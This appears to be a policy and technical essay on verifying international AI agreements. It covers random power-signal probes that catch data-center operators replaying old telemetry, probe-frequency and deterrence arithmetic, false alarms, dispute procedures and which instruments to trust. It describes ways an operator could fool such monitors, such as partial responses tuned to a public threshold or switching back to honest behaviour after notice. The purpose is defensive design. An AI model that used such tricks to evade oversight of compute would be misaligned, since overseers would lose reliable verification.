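The closest thing to a trial was an experiment by Alexakis and colleagues, meant to show that a malicious customer could disturb the grid. They got permission to switch the load on several nodes of one of the world's 20 largest supercomputers on and off once per second. The supply voltage in their laboratory, about a kilometre away and connected through the same substation, began to oscillate at the same rate, by 0.2 V from peak to trough. This is encouraging for a verifier, because a deliberate pattern in the computation showed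 up outside the building even though the machine reportedly had batteries and flywheels to buffer its load. But the pattern was regular and the researchers knew when it started. They didn't measure how often a test based on this pattern would give the wrong answer, and the nodes used ordinary processors instead of GPUs.

Public evidence doesn't settle the most important input either, because measurements of whole data centers are mostly proprietary. The scatter of 0.5 MW and the 90% carry-over could both be far off, and so could the test length calculated from them.

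A verifier can check these two numbers without disturbing anyone by recording a week of ordinary readings, generating thousands of random sequences that it never sends, and computing c for each one. For 2,240 readings, the values of c should scatter by about 10.6 kW. If they scatter by 21 kW, the test has to be four times as long. The verifier still needs to measure how the accelerators respond, and a good time to do this is before a new site enters service. NERC's alert recommends running a facility at full load and at no load at that stage, where possible, and a verifier who attended could compare its own meter with a load known to everyone present.

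## Judging a pass or a failure

A probe gives probabilistic evidence, so both sides need to agree in advance what follows from a pass or a failure. The 37-minute test of the 10,000-accelerator hall passes an honest hall 99.9% of the time and a replayed recording 5% of the time, so a pass is about 20 times as likely with live readings as with replayed ones. A pass shows that one channel was probably live during those 37 minutes, for the accelerators that took part.

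*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into four tasks: confirming that the operator did the computing it declared, that this computing follows the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that no secret data centers exist. A live power reading mainly helps to find undeclared work in known data centers. It can't show that the operator ran the workload it declared, because a forbidden model can draw the same power as a permitted one, so the verifier also has to rerun samples of the declared work. It also can't reveal accelerators that the operator left off its list. To find those, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory and send inspectors to count them and install cameras, which they expect to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers.

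Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. Suppose probes catch 99% of hidden jobs in known halls, but the verifier would find only a fifth of secret data centers. The cheat builds a secret data center and has an 80% chance of avoiding detection, however good the probes are.

### How often to probe

Even in a known hall, a pass says nothing direct about the hours between probes. Suppose the operator replays old telemetry for a fraction f of the time, and the verifier sends k probes at random moments, each of which catches a replay in progress with probability p. A single probe then catches the operator with probability fp. All k probes miss with probability (1 − fp)^k, so the chance of at least one catch is

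1 − (1 − fp)^k

With p = 0.95, this gives the following chances of catching the operator within a year:

| Share of time spent replaying | 4 probes | 12 probes | 52 probes | 365 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 11% | 39% | 97% |
| 5% | 18% | 44% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 33% | 70% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 25% | 66% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A 95% chance of detecting replay takes about 3/(fp) probes. By the same arithmetic, after 52 passes in a year the verifier can say with 95% confidence that replay occurred no more than about 6% of the time, or three weeks. After 365 passes, the limit falls to about three days.

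The fraction f has to cover accelerators as well as hours. A hidden training run that lasts two months would overlap with eight or nine weekly probes, so a verifier that tested the whole hall each time would almost certainly catch it. But if the run uses a tenth of the accelerators and each probe goes to a random part of the hall, the chance of catching it falls to about 58%. Daily probes would raise that chance to 99.8%.

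The value of p depends on how quickly the operator can return to honest behaviour. An operator given ten minutes' notice could stop the hidden job, switch back to live telemetry and run the test honestly, and the probe would find nothing wrong. If this works half the time, p is halved, which has the same effect as halving f. If it always works, p is zero and more probes don't help.

The verifier can make this harder by comparing the telemetry with its own meter over the minutes before and after the notice. Suppose 32 accelerators in a rack were training at 700 W each while their replayed telemetry showed 400 W each. When the operator stops the job and lowers the load to match the telemetry, the reading on the rack's meter falls by about 10 kW, but the telemetry shows no such fall. The mismatch is easy to see on a rack whose other load varies by 2 kW, but it would be hidden by the 500 kW variation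 on the feed to the whole hall.

Shorter, weaker probes catch more cheating for the same amount of computing. A test with a 35% miss rate takes about 54% as long as one with a 5% miss rate, so the verifier can run nearly twice as many and expect 27% more catches. But the number of false alarms also nearly doubles.

### Deterrence

The verifier doesn't need to catch every replay if the prospect of being caught is enough to discourage it. Cryptographers call an opponent that will cheat only if it can stay hidden a covert adversary. Let G be what the operator gains from cheating unnoticed, C what it loses if caught, and P the chance of a catch. Cheating is a bad bet when

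P × C > (1 − P) × G

If an operator would lose three times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating, a 25% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. Four probes a year would then deter it from replaying data a tenth of the time.

Cheating less often doesn't help an operator much if its gain is proportional to the time it spends replaying. For small f, the expected loss is about kfp × C and the expected gain is f × G, where G is now the gain from a full year of replay. The f cancels, so the expected loss exceeds the expected gain whenever kp × C > G. With weekly probes, kp is about 49, so the penalty only has to exceed about 2% of G. The argument fails if most of the value comes at the end, as when the operator can finish training a model in two weeks.

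Deterrence also fails against a government that no longer cares about being caught, which will cheat openly. A government that does care can rehearse on its own copy of the equipment until it knows which tricks work, so trials against amateur opponents will probably overstate p. The cost C also depends on whether others believe the accusation. An operator that can plausibly blame every failed test on a faulty meter can fail many without losing anything.

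### False alarms across many halls

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds strict, but across many halls it produces a steady supply of false accusations:

| Number of honest halls | False alarms per year, weekly tests | False alarms per year, daily tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 365 |

A failure is more likely to indicate replayed data when cheating is more common. If one hall in 100 replays its telemetry a tenth of the time, about half of all failures are caused by replay. If only one hall in 1,000 does, about 9% are.

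A second test with a fresh secret filters out most chance failures. An honest hall fails both tests by chance once in a million pairs, so with weekly tests at 1,000 halls, this would happen about once in 19 years.

Equipment faults are different because they cause a failure every time. Suppose one hall in 1,000 has a meter whose clock has drifted by a few seconds. Even if one hall in 100 is cheating as above, bad clocks would cause slightly more than half of the double failures. Two failed tests alone do not justify accusing an operator.

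### After a failure

I would put these steps into the agreement, in this order:

1. **Repeat the test.** The verifier sends a new random sequence within the hour, before it tells the operator that the first test failed. An operator that learns of a failure can stop replaying, so a pass on the repeat makes bad luck more likely but doesn't prove it. The verifier should keep count. With weekly tests, an honest hall has a 0.13% chance of failing two or more of them in a year by chance, so a second failure months later justifies a closer look.
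2. **Rule out faults.** Both sides check the clocks, the power limits, any batteries or power-smoothing settings, and whether all the chosen accelerators were working.
3. **Compare the telemetry with the external meter.** If the meter shows the response and the telemetry doesn't, the operator ran the test but reported other readings. If the telemetry shows it and the meter doesn't, either someone edited the telemetry or the meter is on the wrong cable. If neither shows it, the accelerators probably never ran the pattern.
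4. **Inspect.** Inspectors trace the cables, check the accelerators' serial numbers, look for resistors soldered onto the boards, and watch while the test runs again.

The search for faults needs a limit. An operator might argue that its meter's clock was wrong and ask the verifier to look for the response at other delays. In the 37-minute test that changes level every second, a recording has a 5% chance of passing at any one delay, but a 95% chance if the verifier tries 60 delays and accepts the best. Keeping the overall miss rate at 5% across all 60 takes a 65-minute test, so the agreement should fix the range of delays before anyone sees the data.

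Baker and colleagues suggest a similar escalation for ambiguous findings of any kind. It starts with a request for clarification, for which they note that arms control studies recommend a standing commission of experts. The verifier can then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, for instance by sampling more often. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, sometimes has a facility's whole inventory recounted after unclear findings. The next steps are more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of some or all of the operator's accelerators, and partial penalties, which are meant to stop an operator from hiding a large violation in a series of ambiguous small ones.

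A shutdown should come late in the response to a failed test. At $3 per accelerator-hour, closing the hall for a day wastes $720,000 of accelerator time, three times the cost of testing it daily for a year. A one-day shutdown for each of the 52 yearly false alarms in the table would cost $37 million.

Sometimes a person has to judge the result by reading job records or code that the operator considers secret. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe human assessors who work in a facility that both sides monitor and send out one bit per judgment. Nobody can wipe an assessor's memory afterwards, so Harack and colleagues suggest banning assessors from working for any government or major AI company for some years. For extreme cases they suggest years of living in isolation, though they expect this to be unworkable in most situations.

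### How an honest operator can contest a result

A careless or dishonest verifier could claim after the test that it had sent a different sequence, and an honest operator's readings would fail the test against that sequence 95% of the time. To prevent this, the verifier sends the operator a hash of the sequence before the test and reveals the sequence afterwards. The operator can then check that the sequence matches the hash and repeat the calculation. The verifier has to mix a long random value into the hash, because there are only about a million sequences of 20 on-off values and the operator could otherwise find the right one before the test by trying them all.

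The operator may also want to keep the raw meter readings secret, since they can reveal how its models work. The sealed device proposed earlier would delete each reading, which leaves nothing to check in a dispute. The device could instead give the readings to the operator and send the verifier only a hash of each minute's readings, again with a random value mixed in. If the operator contests a result, it hands over the readings for the disputed minutes, and the verifier uses the hashes to check that they haven't been changed.

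For this to work, both sides have to log:

- the hash of the sequence, the sequence itself, and the times at which the verifier sent it and the accelerators received it
- the identity of each accelerator that took part, and its answers to the test calculations
- the raw readings from the telemetry and the meter, with the measured difference between their clocks
- the power limits, smoothing settings and battery activity during the test
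- the version of the test software, the threshold and the response measured at calibration
- repairs, failed accelerators and any request from the grid company to delay a test

Storage isn't an obstacle. One eight-byte power reading per second from each of 10,000 accelerators adds up to about 2.5 terabytes a year.

### Which instrument to trust

When the telemetry and the meter disagree, the verifier has to decide which to believe, and researchers differ on where verification should rest.

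Protected counters inside the chip come closest to the computation, and Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But the verifier has to trust the chip's maker, and security features on today's chips have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and secure start-up. Replacing four million H100s with better-protected chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

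A verifier can build external power meters itself and attach them to existing equipment. But power use is a poor guide to what a chip computes, because an accelerator may run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its peak computing speed depending on the job. Scher and Thiergart expect that identifying workloads from power use will be hard when the opponent is a government.

Recording a cluster's traffic, with the hashes and reruns described earlier, shows what the accelerators received and sent. This makes it suitable for checking rules about what a model may be used for, which no power meter can do. But according to Baker and colleagues, the strongest version requires new hardware next to the chips, and the recorded data is useful only if it is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. A cheater could also try to send data past the recorders by radio or along the power lines.

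In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the blogger nacicankaya reports that about 40 people from universities, companies, think tanks and non-profits met in Berkeley and mostly agreed on a starting design. The design adds devices to existing data centers and uses a separate cluster to check the operator's claims, with strict limits on what information can leave that cluster. It doesn't rely on either side's chips being trustworthy. Harack and colleagues also think equipment outside the chip is more likely to be acceptable to both governments, although they want more research on both approaches.

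Several layers together can be much stronger than any one of them. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting past another, so if the two are independent, the chance of getting past both is 1%. But layers are rarely fully independent, because an operator that prepares to fake its counters will probably prepare to fake the meter's response as well. Whistleblowers are a more independent layer, because replaying telemetry takes engineers to write and run the software, and any of them might report it.

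I would rely first on a meter the verifier owns, because it needs no new chips, and use the accelerators' own counters to locate a discrepancy. Traffic recording is worth its extra cost when the agreement limits what models do as well as how much computing they use. The verifier could also probe the recorders by sending the cluster a random request and checking that it appears in the recorded traffic.

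### A public test with a secret sequence

Two governments that distrust each other will only accept a test that both can examine. The operator will therefore know how the test works, and the verifier has to assume this from the start. Rahman and Tajdari call it a disaster scenario if the operator knows exactly how their classifier works, but in an agreement between states this would be normal.

Cryptographers have long designed ciphers on the assumption that the enemy knows everything except the key. Harack and colleagues recommend the same division for AI verification, with open infrastructure that outsiders can search for flaws and secret test content so that nobody can prepare for a particular test. A random probe fits this division well because the method, threshold and hardware can all be public while the sequence, timing and choice of accelerators stay secret until the test is over.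 The proof behind dynamic watermarking assumes a dishonest sensor that knows everything except the random signal.

If the verifier publishes the threshold, the operator can work out how much of the response it can skip and still be likely to pass. In the 37-minute test, a full response averages 50 kW and the threshold is about 17 kW. An operator that runs the pattern on half of the 200 accelerators and keeps a hidden job on the rest averages 25 kW, which passes about three quarters of the time. Keeping the threshold secret would be a weak defence, because the operator can calculate it from the error rates. The verifier should instead demand a correct answer from every accelerator, or quadruple the length of the test to two and a half hours, which cuts the chance that a half response passes to 5%.

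### What the main proposals and existing rules require

Most of the active tests in the main verification proposals aren't designed to detect replayed sensor data. Scher and Thiergart describe a challenge-response probe of a chip's location, in which the chip answers servers around the world that time its replies. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning random segments of declared work. For power meters, they suggest measuring either very frequently or at random times, so that an operator can't behave well only when someone is measuring. This adds no signal to the load, so it wouldn't by itself expose a recording. Harack and colleagues describe an escrow in which a state commits to secret information, such as a list of its sites, and reveals parts of it when challenged. They warn that without random or targeted challenges, the information could be a lie.

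No law, accord or treaty appears to require active probes of a data center's telemetry yet. Harack and colleagues think that rules on data-center computations are impossible to verify today but would become verifiable after five years of serious effort. They also point out that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable, so governments will have to decide how much certainty they need, in practice by choosing k and the false-alarm rate.

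Arms control offers the closest precedents. Inspectors under START tested their neutron detectors with a known source. The treaty also required each side to broadcast the telemetry from its missile test flights and generally barred any action that denied the other side full access to it. An AI agreement could copy that clause by forbidding power-smoothing settings that hide a probe, or at least requiring the operator to turn them off during a test.
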